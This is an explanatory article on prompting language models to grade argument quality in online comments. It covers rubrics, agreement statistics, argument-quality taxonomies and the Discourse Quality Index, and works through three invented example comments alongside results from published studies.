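# Using a Language Model to Score Argument Quality in Online Comments: Rubrics, Scored Examples and the Limits of Reliability

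## Language models as graders of online comments

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Researchers also use these models to grade writing. They give the model a comment from a forum or news site along with written instructions, and the model returns a numerical score for argument quality. A model used this way is called a judge. Argument quality is how well a text supports or contests a claim under stated criteria, which may concern its logic, its persuasive force or its contribution to the discussion.

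Language models are attractive as graders mainly because of their lower cost. Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era*, describe human rating as expensive and slow, and say that human raters often disagree where a criterion leaves room for interpretation. A language model can grade thousands of comments in an afternoon, but whether its scores are trustworthy depends partly on its instructions.

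### The basic prompt

*Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues, 2024) includes the full prompt, meaning all the text that the model receives. The researchers wrote it for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to rate transcribed speech from video discussions, but a prompt for rating comments can use the same parts. The prompt first gives the model the role of an expert helping a research study. It then names the topic, states one criterion and explains a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). It asks for a rating and a one-sentence justification. The earlier contributions follow as context, and the statement to rate comes last. The researchers tried out the wording on ten randomly chosen contributions until the ratings consistently separated good statements from bad ones.

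For a comment section, a prompt of this kind might run as follows:

> You are helping with a study of online discussion. Readers of a local news site are debating a proposal to close the city centre to private cars. The proposal, the earlier comments and one new comment are below. Rate the new comment on this criterion: the writer gives good reasons for their position. Use a whole number from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). Answer with the number and one sentence of explanation.

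The criterion and the scale together make up the rubric, which social scientists call a codebook. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a general survey of the method, distinguishes three kinds of grading. In pointwise grading, the kind described here, the judge grades one text at a time. In pairwise grading it picks the better of two texts, and in listwise grading it orders a whole list.

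Three invented comments on the car proposal will serve as test cases throughout.

> **Comment A (invented).** Bad idea. They trialled this on Mill Street and shop visits fell 12%. Now they want to do it to the whole centre?

> **Comment B (invented).** Thank you all for a thoughtful discussion. I would like to take the two main worries in turn. On health, experts agree that closing a centre to private cars benefits everyone who lives or works there. On trade, experts agree that shops adapt and do well in the long run. I fully understand why some residents and business owners feel anxious, and their concerns deserve a respectful hearing. On balance, however, the case for the closure is strong, and I would encourage the council to proceed.

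> **Comment C (invented).** Yes, the council has clearly never heard of heart attacks and wants us all to die in the street. Or you could read the proposal, which exempts ambulances.

Comment A is short and blunt, and it offers one piece of evidence, from one street. Comment B is long, polite and well ordered, but its whole argument rests on the claim that "experts agree". Comment C is sarcastic and corrects a factual mistake by an earlier commenter. A judge can confirm that correction only if the prompt includes the proposal.

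The wording of the criterion matters as much. To measure justification, Gelauff and colleagues had the judge rate agreement with the sentence "This statement includes examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point." Comment A contains an example. B and C do not, although C's point is correct and settles the question it addresses.

The prompt above is zero-shot, meaning it describes the task without showing any graded comments. A few-shot prompt adds a handful of worked examples. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of opinion change in transcribed group discussions, used both forms on the same material. For justification and novelty, it reused the GPT-4 prompt of Gelauff and colleagues without examples. For stance, meaning how far a speaker supports or opposes the item under discussion, it added six examples specific to each agenda item. These covered the full range of answers, and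 each was followed by a model explanation. They were meant to help the judge read strength of support the same way across agenda items.

A language model chooses its rating at random, according to probabilities it calculates. It produces text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and a digit such as "4" is normally one token. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token it could produce next. Suppose that, where the rating belongs, "3" has a probability of 0.5, "4" has 0.3 and "2" has 0.2. Over many runs of the same prompt, about half the ratings will be 3. A setting called temperature makes these probabilities more or less even. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, the probability of a "3" rises to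 about 0.66, and as the temperature approaches 0, the model picks the most likely token almost every time.

### Who scores comments, and for what

Researchers who study forums use language models in place of teams of human coders. *In Bad Faith* (2026) used ChatGPT-4 to sort replies to tweets into good and bad faith, with a codebook in the prompt. To provide a standard of comparison, two people independently labelled 400 randomly selected tweet-reply pairs, and a third settled disagreements. Assigning a label poses the same difficulty as assigning a score. Comment C has both a sarcastic tone, which the codebook lists as a sign of bad faith, and a concern for accuracy, which it lists as a sign of good faith.

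A second use is evaluating moderation. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform hosts small video discussions without a human moderator. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports more than 30,000 participants between 2018 and 2025. When someone has been silent for three minutes, the software may show a "nudge", a pop-up inviting that person to speak. A 2024 study by Gelauff and colleagues tested whether nudges get people to speak and whether they produce filler. The software had sent 27,899 nudges and randomly withheld another 5,222 for comparison. Within 30 seconds, 10.4% of the nudged participants asked to speak, against 6.4% of those whose nudge was withheld. GPT-4 scored the statements that followed on four criteria. Those made after a nudge scored 0.03 to 0.07 points higher than those made after a withheld nudge, a negligible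 difference on a five-point scale. The nudges therefore increased contributions without lowering their measured quality. The researchers estimated that scoring a 45-minute discussion cost under $4, about a quarter of the cost of one annotator on California's minimum wage. They also noted that each score took less than two seconds, fast enough to steer a live discussion.

Ranking is the use of comment scores that ordinary readers are most likely to notice. In *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect, Trustworthiness*, Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024) showed 460 American news readers mock-ups of New York Times comment sections with ten comments each. Some readers saw the newspaper's own order, while others saw the comments that scored highest for constructiveness, defined as specific or well-reasoned points made without disrespect or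 provocation. The scores came from a trained classifier, not a prompted language model. Under a political opinion piece, the constructive selection raised perceived informativeness from 2.13 to 2.69 and perceived trustworthiness from 1.89 to 2.35, both on four-point scales. It did not make readers significantly more likely to return, and many complained about the length of the comments. Under a restaurant article, only perceived informativeness improved.

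*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested ranking in real social media feeds instead of a mock-up. A browser extension sent the first batch of posts to the researchers' server before the user saw them, and one of the competing algorithms moved posts and comments up according to predicted conversational qualities. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) did use language-model scores, for comments on a mental health peer-support forum, but they measured general quality, not argument quality. Sorting by those scores would have raised the quality of the top comment by up to 39% over the platform's own order. That figure is an upper bound because the same scores both produced the new order and measured the improvement.

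### From crowd ratings to prompted judges

Until recently, scoring comments automatically required many human ratings. For the classifiers that Saltz and colleagues used, three to ten crowd workers tagged each of several thousand comments as constructive or not. The share of yes votes became the comment's label, so six yes votes out of ten gave 0.6. Engineers then trained a language model to predict that share for comments nobody had rated. Given a constructive and an unconstructive comment, the classifier scored the constructive one higher about 86% of the time.

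A classifier of this kind measures only what its raters tagged, and adding a criterion requires a new round of rating. Users therefore tend to combine existing scores. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) ranked comments by the average of seven ready-made attributes from Perspective API, a Google service. Reasoning is one of the seven and has the same weight as compassion or personal story. Other researchers built composite indices for deliberation, such as AQuA. Trained classifiers remain in use. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, used argument-quality classifiers to choose which of seven language models to study as writers of counter-arguments.

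Prompting a language model to grade comments removed the need to train a separate classifier for each criterion. In *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes*, Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2025) report that tasks across the field that once required a classifier and annotated data now go to general models such as GPT-5. An early test for argument quality, *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024), prompted GPT-3 and PaLM 2 without examples. Both models rated more consistently than human novices or experts, and PaLM 2 reached moderately high agreement with the experts. Several generations of models later, *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) still started from the open question of whether language models reliably reproduce human judgements.

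### How researchers measure agreement

Part of the reason is that "agreement" has several meanings. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of texts to which two raters give the same rating. It can make raters look more consistent than they are when one answer is common. Suppose two people sort 100 comments by whether they contain a reason, and each says yes 90 times. They agree on 84 yeses and 4 noes, so percent agreement is 88%. But two people who each assigned 90 yeses at random would agree about 82% of the time.

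Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. Its formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), which here gives (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement differently, with an estimate that shrinks as ratings concentrate on one answer. In this example, that estimate is 0.18 and AC1 is 0.85. The same ratings can therefore look poor or good depending on the statistic, so a reader needs to know which one a study reports.

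Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can weight disagreements by their size. On a numerical scale it usually squares the distance between ratings, so a disagreement between 3 and 5 counts four times as much as one between 3 and 4. Kappa in its basic form counts both equally.

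Correlation instead measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson correlation is 1 when the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line. Spearman correlation is the same calculation applied to ranks, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Neither changes if every score in one set is raised by the same amount, as these invented ratings show.

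| | Person | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Comment 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Comment 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Comment 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Comment 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Mean | 3.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Percent agreement with the person | | 0% | 40% |
| Cohen's kappa | | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared distances) | | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Pearson correlation | | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Spearman correlation | | 1.00 | 0.50 |

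Judge X scores every comment exactly one point lower than the person does, so it never matches the person's score, but both correlations are perfect. Judge Y has the right average and matches twice, but it gives the person's favourite comment the same score as a middling one. X is therefore better for ranking comments, while Y is better for estimating their average quality unless X's scores are corrected by adding one point.

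Average scores from models and human raters also differ in practice. In the study by Gelauff and colleagues, GPT-4 gave 30 transcribed statements an average of 2.50 for justification, while human annotators gave them 3.14. For building on earlier statements, GPT-4's average was higher than the annotators', at 4.03 against 3.79. These differences do not undermine the study's comparison of nudged and unprompted speakers, because the same model scored both groups and a constant difference cancels out. But if a site hid every comment scoring below 3, a model as strict as GPT-4 was on justification would hide comments that human raters would have let through.

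## What a good argument in a comment is

A score for argument quality means little without a definition of quality. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 103 collections of rated arguments and describes the taxonomy from *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) as the most commonly adopted. The taxonomy draws on theories of argument from Aristotle onward and has 15 dimensions: three main ones, eleven sub-dimensions and overall quality. Researchers still use it, and in 2026 *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* had language models compare pairs of arguments on the three main dimensions.

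### Cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness

An argument has a conclusion and one or more premises, which are the reasons for accepting the conclusion. Its quality has a logical side, called cogency, a rhetorical side, called effectiveness, and a dialectical side, called reasonableness, which concerns the disagreement as a whole.

| Main dimension | Sub-dimension | A text does well if ... |
|---|---|---|
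| Cogency | Local acceptability | its premises are rationally worthy of belief |
| | Local relevance | its premises count for or against the conclusion |
| | Local sufficiency | its premises together make it rational to draw the conclusion |
| Effectiveness | Credibility | it makes the author seem worthy of belief |
| | Emotional appeal | it stirs feelings that open the audience to the argument |
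| | Clarity | its language is correct, unambiguous and no more complex than necessary |
| | Appropriateness | its style suits the issue and supports credibility and emotion |
| | Arrangement | it presents the issue, arguments and conclusion in the right order |
| Reasonableness | Global acceptability | the audience accepts both the arguments and the way the author puts them |
| | Global relevance | it helps people reach a conclusion on the issue |
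| | Global sufficiency | it adequately rebuts the objections that one could anticipate |

"Local" refers to a single argument and "global" to the wider discussion. In the debate about closing the city centre to cars, someone might object that the council has raised parking fees twice this year. Anyone can check that premise, so it is acceptable, but it has little local relevance because it gives little reason to oppose the closure.

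The main dimensions overlap by design. Wachsmuth and colleagues expect cogency to help an argument persuade, and they expect a reasonable argument to be cogent.

### Deliberative quality

Deliberative quality is how well a contribution serves a shared discussion. The best-known measure is the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues designed for hand-coding parliamentary speeches (*Measuring Political Deliberation*, 2003). *From DQI to C-DQI* (Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues, 2026) still calls it the de facto standard. The DQI is based on the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect accepts its consequences, and that people discover such norms by giving and criticising reasons.

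Coders first look for a demand, meaning a proposal about what decision to take. They ignore any part of a speech without one, such as a clarifying question, and code the rest on seven criteria.

| Criterion | Lowest code | Highest code |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: an interruption disturbs the speaker | 1: the speaker can take part normally |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason | 3: at least two complete justifications |
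| Content of justification | 0: appeals to group interests | 2: appeals to the common good |
| Respect for groups | 0: only negative statements | 2: at least one explicitly positive statement |
| Respect for others' demands | 0: only negative statements | 2: at least one explicitly positive statement |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them | 3: acknowledges and values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: holds to a fixed position | 2: offers a compromise that fits the agenda |

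Level of justification is the criterion closest to argument quality. A speech gets a 1 if it gives a reason without linking it to the demand, or if it only offers illustrations. It gets a 2 if it makes one complete link between a reason and the demand. Coders judge whether the inference is complete, not whether its content is good. Steenbergen and colleagues acknowledge that critics want more attention to substance.

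Some of these criteria need changing for online use. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), a study of group chats, replaced the participation criterion with general engagement in the conversation. A language model checked whether each message was relevant to the policy discussion before scoring it.

### Truth, persuasion, popularity and civility

A weak argument can have a true conclusion. Closing the centre may turn out to be good for health and trade, but comment B would still be a poor argument for it because it offers only unnamed experts. A cogent argument can also lead to a false conclusion. Wachsmuth and colleagues require premises to be acceptable rather than true because the truth is often unclear. A judge with no data on Mill Street can assess whether comment A's 12% is believable, but not whether it is correct, so a comment with a high cogency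 score still needs fact-checking.

Effectiveness is about how well an argument persuades its target audience, not just one reader. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. *ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026) counts 11,643 deltas in just over a million comments. A comment may fail to earn a delta because its argument is bad or because the poster is stubborn.

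Votes record popularity, which depends on who is reading and what they already believe. *Bridging Argument Quality and Deliberative Quality Annotations with Adapters* (Falk and Lapesa, 2023) lists users' votes on the debate site Kialo as a separate dimension, "impact", alongside 19 others such as cogency and clarity.

Civility is harder to separate, because the DQI includes respect. Steenbergen and colleagues still left politeness out of the index, because institutions often require polite forms that reveal little about genuine respect. In the House of Commons debate they coded, members called each other "honourable" while attacking each other's positions. Other researchers include civility in their measures. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) uses a discussion quality index that adds standardised scores for question-asking, responsiveness, elaboration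 and positive tone, and counts toxicity against the total. This index is a sensible measure of how pleasant and engaged a conversation is, but it doesn't test whether the reasons support the conclusion.

### Three comments, several rankings

The table gives one defensible set of scores for the three invented comments. The first six rows use a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and the last two use the DQI's codes.

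| | A (Mill Street) | B ("experts agree") | C (ambulances) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local acceptability | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Local relevance | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Local sufficiency | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Cogency | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Effectiveness | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Reasonableness | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| DQI level of justification | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | not coded |
| DQI respect for counterarguments | 0 | 3 | not coded |

C is the most cogent of the three comments. It concludes only that the worry about ambulances is mistaken, and the exemption in the proposal is enough to establish that. A's premise is believable, but one street is limited evidence about a whole centre. B's premises would be sufficient if they were acceptable, but few policies benefit "everyone", and the comment names no expert.

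Ranking by effectiveness reverses the order. These scores apply to undecided readers who value courtesy. Readers tired of speeches might rank B and C the other way around.

All three comments get a middling score for reasonableness, but for different reasons. A adds a useful fact but doesn't address the case for the closure. B responds politely to both main worries but gives readers no way to test its answers. C refutes a false objection, but in a tone that the person who raised it is unlikely to accept.

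B does best on the DQI because it explicitly values the other side's concerns. A strict coder would not score C at all, because it contains no demand. For A, the coder must decide whether Mill Street is only an illustration, which earns a 1, or part of a complete inference, which earns a 2.

Real discussions show the same pattern. *What Pulls the Strings?* (2025) rated arguments about the usability of five open-source software projects. In one project, Atom, comments tended to score higher than the opening posts on cogency and effectiveness but lower on reasonableness.

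### How comments differ from essays

Essay writers usually state their claim and explain how the evidence supports it, but commenters often do neither. Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse*, tried to label the parts of arguments in online texts about education. They found that writers sometimes left the claim implicit and almost never stated the warrant, the step that explains why the evidence supports the claim. Comment A's warrant would be that the whole centre will respond as Mill Street did. A rater has to supply that step, and a generous rater may supply a better one than the writer had in mind. Under the DQI, a coder can count an implicit link as complete only if the coder has no reasonable doubt that all participants understand it.

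People also often make claims through questions, commands and reported speech, as Jo, Visser and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Implicitly Asserted Propositions in Argumentation*. The writer of Comment A, for example, uses the closing question to make a claim, not to ask for information.

An ironic comment means the opposite of what it literally says. Read literally, C's first sentence accuses the council of wanting residents to die. A rater who recognises the sarcasm still has to decide how to score it. Steenbergen and colleagues coded a sarcastic remark about "man-free zones" as disrespect, although it also made a point about consistency. They note that some theorists regard humour as a virtue in debate because it can encourage openness, and that the DQI has no category for it.

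Many comments make sense only within their thread. C, for example, looks like a strange outburst without the earlier comment about ambulances. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (Wachsmuth and Werner, 2020) separates dimensions of quality that may be judged from the text's language alone, such as arrangement, from those that require outside information. Relevance depends on context, and acceptability depends on knowledge of the topic.

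Comments are also short. The median in the ChangeMyView collection is 59 words. The comments that Habernal and Gurevych labelled averaged 164 words, against roughly 700 for blog posts and articles. Their raters agreed far better on the parts of an argument in comments and forum posts (an alpha of 0.60) than in blog posts and articles (0.09). Length may be part of the reason, since agreement also fell as comments got longer, but Habernal and Gurevych draw no general conclusion from that. Short comments leave little room to answer objections. Even among the texts that Wachsmuth and colleagues collected from debate websites, 231 of 304 received the lowest score for global sufficiency, and only one received the highest. Most comments will therefore score at the bottom of a rubric that requires rebuttals.

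### How far people agree

Those texts belong to the Dagstuhl corpus, a collection of 320 short contributions on 16 issues, such as banning plastic water bottles. Seven of the researchers first rated 20 other comments as a trial, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was at most 0.22 on any dimension. They discussed the results and rewrote the guidelines, and three experts then rated every text in the corpus on a scale from 1 to 3.

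According to *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, those three experts reached an alpha of 0.40 across all dimensions, which means their disagreement was about 60% of what chance would produce. They agreed most on reasonableness (0.45) and least on appropriateness and global sufficiency (both 0.17). In the same study, 108 students with no experience in the field used simpler definitions and reached 0.37. The two groups combined reached only 0.25.

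The students' alpha of 0.41 for overall quality overstates their agreement, because where a text had more than three student ratings, the researchers kept the three that agreed best. When Romberg and colleagues repeated the calculation with every rating, the students' alpha fell to 0.23, while the experts' stayed at 0.44. Alpha was 0.14 for crowd workers and 0.13 for experts and students together.

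Coders can agree more often when the criteria are narrower. Two of the DQI's creators agreed on 91.5% of 504 judgements about the Commons debate. For level of justification they agreed on 73%, with a kappa of 0.62. However, they had designed the scheme themselves, and some criteria hardly varied because nobody complained of an interruption or offered a compromise. Agreement also doesn't show that a measure captures the right thing, a point Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues (2009) themselves make about the DQI in *Conclusion and research outlook*.

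### Noise or standpoint

One explanation for low agreement is that every comment has a correct score and each rater misses it by a random amount. If so, the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so the average of nine ratings is off by about a third as much as a single rating. An alpha of 0.40 would then be a reason to hire more raters.

Raters may instead disagree because they judge from different standpoints. Romberg and colleagues favour this view, known as perspectivism, and argue that several assessments of one argument can be valid. For example, a shopkeeper reading comment A may think a 12% fall in visits is enough to reject the closure and give the comment a 3 for sufficiency. The parent of a child with asthma may give it a 1 because it leaves out air quality, and the average of 2 would represent neither opinion.

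People also disagree about which values lie behind an argument. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that a multi-party system would bring in fresh ideas. One reader connects it with equal opportunities for everyone, another with achievement and personal security. A majority label would erase one of these readings. The researchers also trained models to predict from the text alone whether annotators would disagree. Their best model had an F1 score of 0.80, against 0.51 for random guessing. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms.) Careless slips would be hard to predict from the text, so this result suggests that they don't explain all the disagreement. Ambiguous wording could still explain it, though, and these annotators were identifying values, not rating quality.

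Nabhani and colleagues found stable differences between raters on another task, in which seven students decided which of 620 posts and comments contained a story. When the researchers split the material randomly in two, the students' order from strictest to most lenient was the same in both halves, which random error would not produce. A researcher can adjust for a rater who always marks low, but no such adjustment will reconcile the shopkeeper and the parent, who disagree about which reasons matter.

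Low alpha alone doesn't show why raters disagree. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) distinguishes disagreement, the visible difference between labels, from subjectivity, which comes from the rater's perspective, and reliability, which is a rater's consistency. Asking the same people to rate the same comments again would help separate them, because careless errors would change and firm opinions would mostly stay the same. Romberg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate error from legitimate difference. They point out that even the Dagstuhl experts, who had developed the taxonomy, agreed only moderately, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain all the disagreement. Only 24 of the 103 collections they reviewed include individual ratings, so nobody can investigate the question for most of the others.

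The choice of raters has a large effect. Romberg and colleagues calculated that a model predicting the Dagstuhl experts' average ratings for overall quality perfectly would still miss the students' average by 0.69 points, on a scale whose lowest and highest scores are only two points apart.

### One score or several

A site that ranks comments needs a single order, and some evidence suggests that one score can summarise the dimensions. In the Dagstuhl corpus, overall quality correlates at 0.84 with cogency, 0.81 with effectiveness and 0.86 with reasonableness. Falk and Lapesa found that a model could learn most of their 20 dimensions as weighted combinations of the others. But the Dagstuhl correlations may exaggerate the overlap, because they compare scores that the same person gave to the same text, and a good general impression can raise all of them.

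A comment can score higher on one dimension of argument quality and lower on another. In the Commons debate, level of justification, appeals to the common good and respect for groups rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.79. Respect for others' demands correlated negatively with every other component, with correlations between −0.43 and −0.83. That result rests on only nine speeches, and Steenbergen and colleagues suspect that party competition after an election explains it. Still, including that component in a total score would have partly cancelled out the others.

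Any combined score also needs weights, and theory does not determine them. Shizgal and colleagues note that the DQI has no standard procedure for combining its criteria. They convert each one to a four-point scale and take the average, so freedom from interruption counts as much as giving reasons. Behrendt and colleagues describe AQuA, which combines 20 dimensions into one score for a comment.

The three invented comments show how much information a combined score can lose. If cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness count equally, A, B and C all average 2. If cogency counts double, C gets 2.25, A stays at 2 and B falls to 1.75. With separate scores, a moderator would see that B needs evidence and C a better tone. Falk and Lapesa conclude that neither a single dimension nor a combined score adequately captures argument quality, and they suggest using separate dimensions to explain why a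 comment needs a moderator's attention.

The choice of cut-off is also a judgment. Bächtiger and Lindell note that research on deliberation has not established threshold values for high or low quality, so a site that hides every comment scoring below 2 has to justify that number itself.

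## Writing the rubric

### Choosing the criteria

Every extra criterion costs money and gives raters one more thing to disagree about. Liu (2026), in *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft, therefore kept only three of the DQI's criteria for scoring speeches in the British parliament: level of justification, respect for groups and response to counterarguments. (Liu counts six criteria, leaving out respect for others' demands.) Liu dropped participation because the Speaker of the House of Commons controls who talks. Liu also dropped content of justification, because theorists dispute whether appeals to the common good deserve the top score, and constructive politics, because adversarial debates contain few compromises. Liu acknowledges that the shorter list gives no credit for personal testimony or emotional expression.

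The criteria can come from theory or from the kind of text the judge will score. Shizgal and colleagues compared the two approaches on committee meetings of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write a codebook from academic papers on deliberation, and others from ten transcripts. They used Gemini Notebook, another Google tool, to write one from papers and transcripts together. Six models then applied these codebooks and the original DQI to 100 other transcripts.

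| Codebook | Agreement between models (alpha) | Correlation with a separate quality measure |
|---|---|---|
| Data-led (three versions) | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.59 to 0.62 |
| Theory-led | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Combined | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Original DQI | 0.40 | 0.59 |

Another language model, GPT-6 Luna, provided the separate measure by rating every run of three consecutive turns as good or bad deliberation. It matched human annotators on 82% of 50 test exchanges, after the researchers discarded the exchanges on which the annotators disagreed.

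The data-led codebooks had higher agreement partly because their criteria are easier to judge. One criterion, procedural decorum (whether people wait their turn and avoid shouting), reached an alpha of 0.83. None of these codebooks has a criterion for level of justification, where alpha was only 0.20 with the theory-led codebook and 0.08 with the DQI. Someone who chose a codebook for its high agreement would therefore measure how people behave in meetings instead of the reasons they give.

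The low figures for justification may not apply to comments. The models scored segments of up to 1,500 words in which several people might speak, and a single score for all their reasons is hard to interpret. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, two models applied the DQI's justification scale to single chat messages, and their scores correlated at 0.82.

### One question or several

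A single question about overall quality costs the least to run, but it leaves the weighting of each aspect of the argument to the model. Separate questions about each aspect can go in one prompt or in individual prompts.

The usual reason for separate prompts is the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on others. Comment B's courtesy, for example, might raise its evidence score. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) scores one criterion at a time in its main method for this reason. The strength of the effect in language models is less clear. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in 12 models that graded essays. The models showed more of it than some human raters and less than others, and the result changed so much with the choice of human comparison that the researchers call even their own planned comparison uninterpretable.

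In *ConQRet*, Dhole, Shu and Agichtein (2024) tried the opposite approach with the models of the time, putting the definitions of all 15 dimensions of the taxonomy by Wachsmuth and colleagues into one prompt and asking for 15 ratings at once. They compared the results with those from *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, which had rated each dimension separately. The table shows agreement with the experts who rated the Dagstuhl corpus.

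| Set-up | Average alpha over 14 dimensions | Alpha for overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, a separate call for each dimension | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| GPT-3.5, one call | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5, three one-call runs averaged | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o, three one-call runs averaged | 0.48 | 0.48 |

With GPT-3.5, a single call did worse than separate calls on the dimensions but better on overall quality, possibly because the prompt included an instruction to base overall quality on the other ratings, which aren't available in a separate call. The larger gains came from using the newer model, GPT-4o, and from averaging three runs, each with the dimensions in a different order. Changing the order alone moved GPT-4o's alpha for overall quality between 0.35 and 0.50. Dhole and colleagues did not run GPT-4o with separate calls, so their results don't show which format suits a better model.

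Later evidence favours separate calls. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites work by Huynh and colleagues on essay scoring and instruction following, in which scoring each criterion in a separate call tended to bring judges' scores closer to people's, while more complex rubrics tended to move them further away. Separate calls require the judge to process the comment and its context again for every criterion, which adds a lot of computation with 15 criteria but little with two or three.

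### Describing the scale points

If a prompt says only "rate the reasons from 0 to 3", each judge has to decide what a 2 means. Liu's rubric describes every point on its scale for level of justification.

| Score | Scale description |
|---|---|
| 0 | A claim with no reason, for example that facial recognition must be banned in public |
| 1 | Inferior: one weak reason, for example that the thing is simply wrong |
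| 2 | Qualified: a reader can recognise an argument and pick out its premise |
| 3 | Sophisticated: more than one premise, and the speaker spells out how they connect |

Liu and a trained collaborator independently scored 200 contributions to debates on public safety, each 20 to 200 words long. Four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5) scored them with the same rubric. Each model scored each contribution five times per criterion. Liu took the median of each model's five scores, then the median across the four models.

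| | Liu and collaborator (AC1) | Panel and Liu (AC1) | Panel and collaborator (AC1) | Liu and collaborator (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Respect for groups | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Counterarguments | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.05 |

The panel agreed with Liu about as well as the collaborator did, as measured by AC1. But the two humans' agreement was not far above chance on weighted kappa (last column), the measure Liu had originally planned to rely on. Weighted kappa counts a disagreement between neighbouring scores as a smaller one. The two statistics differ because most speeches got the same score. On respect for groups, about 90% got the middle score, so a high AC1 mostly shows that the raters recognised an ordinary speech and is only weak evidence that they could pick out an unusually good or bad one.

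On counterarguments, a speech scored 0 if it ignored opposing positions, 1 if it acknowledged one without a substantive reply, and 2 if it engaged substantively with the opposing reasons. Liu gave 47.5% of the speeches a 2, while the collaborator gave 1% of them a 2. The description could fairly be read either way. Liu counted any substantive engagement, even if the speaker only reframed the issue, while the collaborator wanted an explicit rebuttal that named the opposing position.

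The two human raters disagreed with each other as much as they did with the panel, while every pair of models reached an AC1 above 0.71. This suggests that the models were not the weak point. The same ambiguity also led the models to different scores. When one speaker answered an objection that nobody had voiced, Haiku gave a 2, Sonnet a 1 and Qwen a 0. Liu concludes that the rubric needs a tighter description of the top score, with worked examples. This is reasonable, but Liu did not test a revised description. The two raters may also hold different ideas of what it means to engage with an opponent, in which case new wording would make them follow one idea without settling which is right.

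In *ArguAgent*, Kleiman, Gao and colleagues (2026) revised a rubric and measured the result. They used 200 answers to a science question, which researchers wrote in the style of middle-school students. An answer scored 0 for no claim, 1 for a claim, 2 for a claim with evidence, 3 for a claim with evidence and reasoning that connects them, and 4 for an argument that also considers other positions. With only the rubric in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scored the answers 0.85 levels too high on average and gave exactly the human score for 42.4% of them. Its most common error was mistaking elaboration for reasoning. It also accepted reasoning without evidence and gave credit for steps the answers left out.

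The human coders had already settled on five principles for cases like these:

- Expanding on a claim is not reasoning.
- Only what the student states counts.
- A chain of logic from assumptions is not evidence.
- Restating the evidence after "because" is not reasoning.
- Explaining a mechanism is reasoning, provided there is also evidence.

The researchers added these principles to the prompt, along with guidance on what counts as evidence and a decision tree. The tree's first question is whether there is a relevant claim (if not, the score is 0), and the second is whether there is specific evidence (if not, the score is 1).

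| Model and prompt | Exact matches | Quadratic weighted kappa | Average difference from human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, rubric only | 42.4% | 0.531 | +0.85 |
| GPT-4o-mini, revised prompt | 50.3% | 0.686 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5.1, revised prompt | 67.6% | 0.687 | −0.06 |
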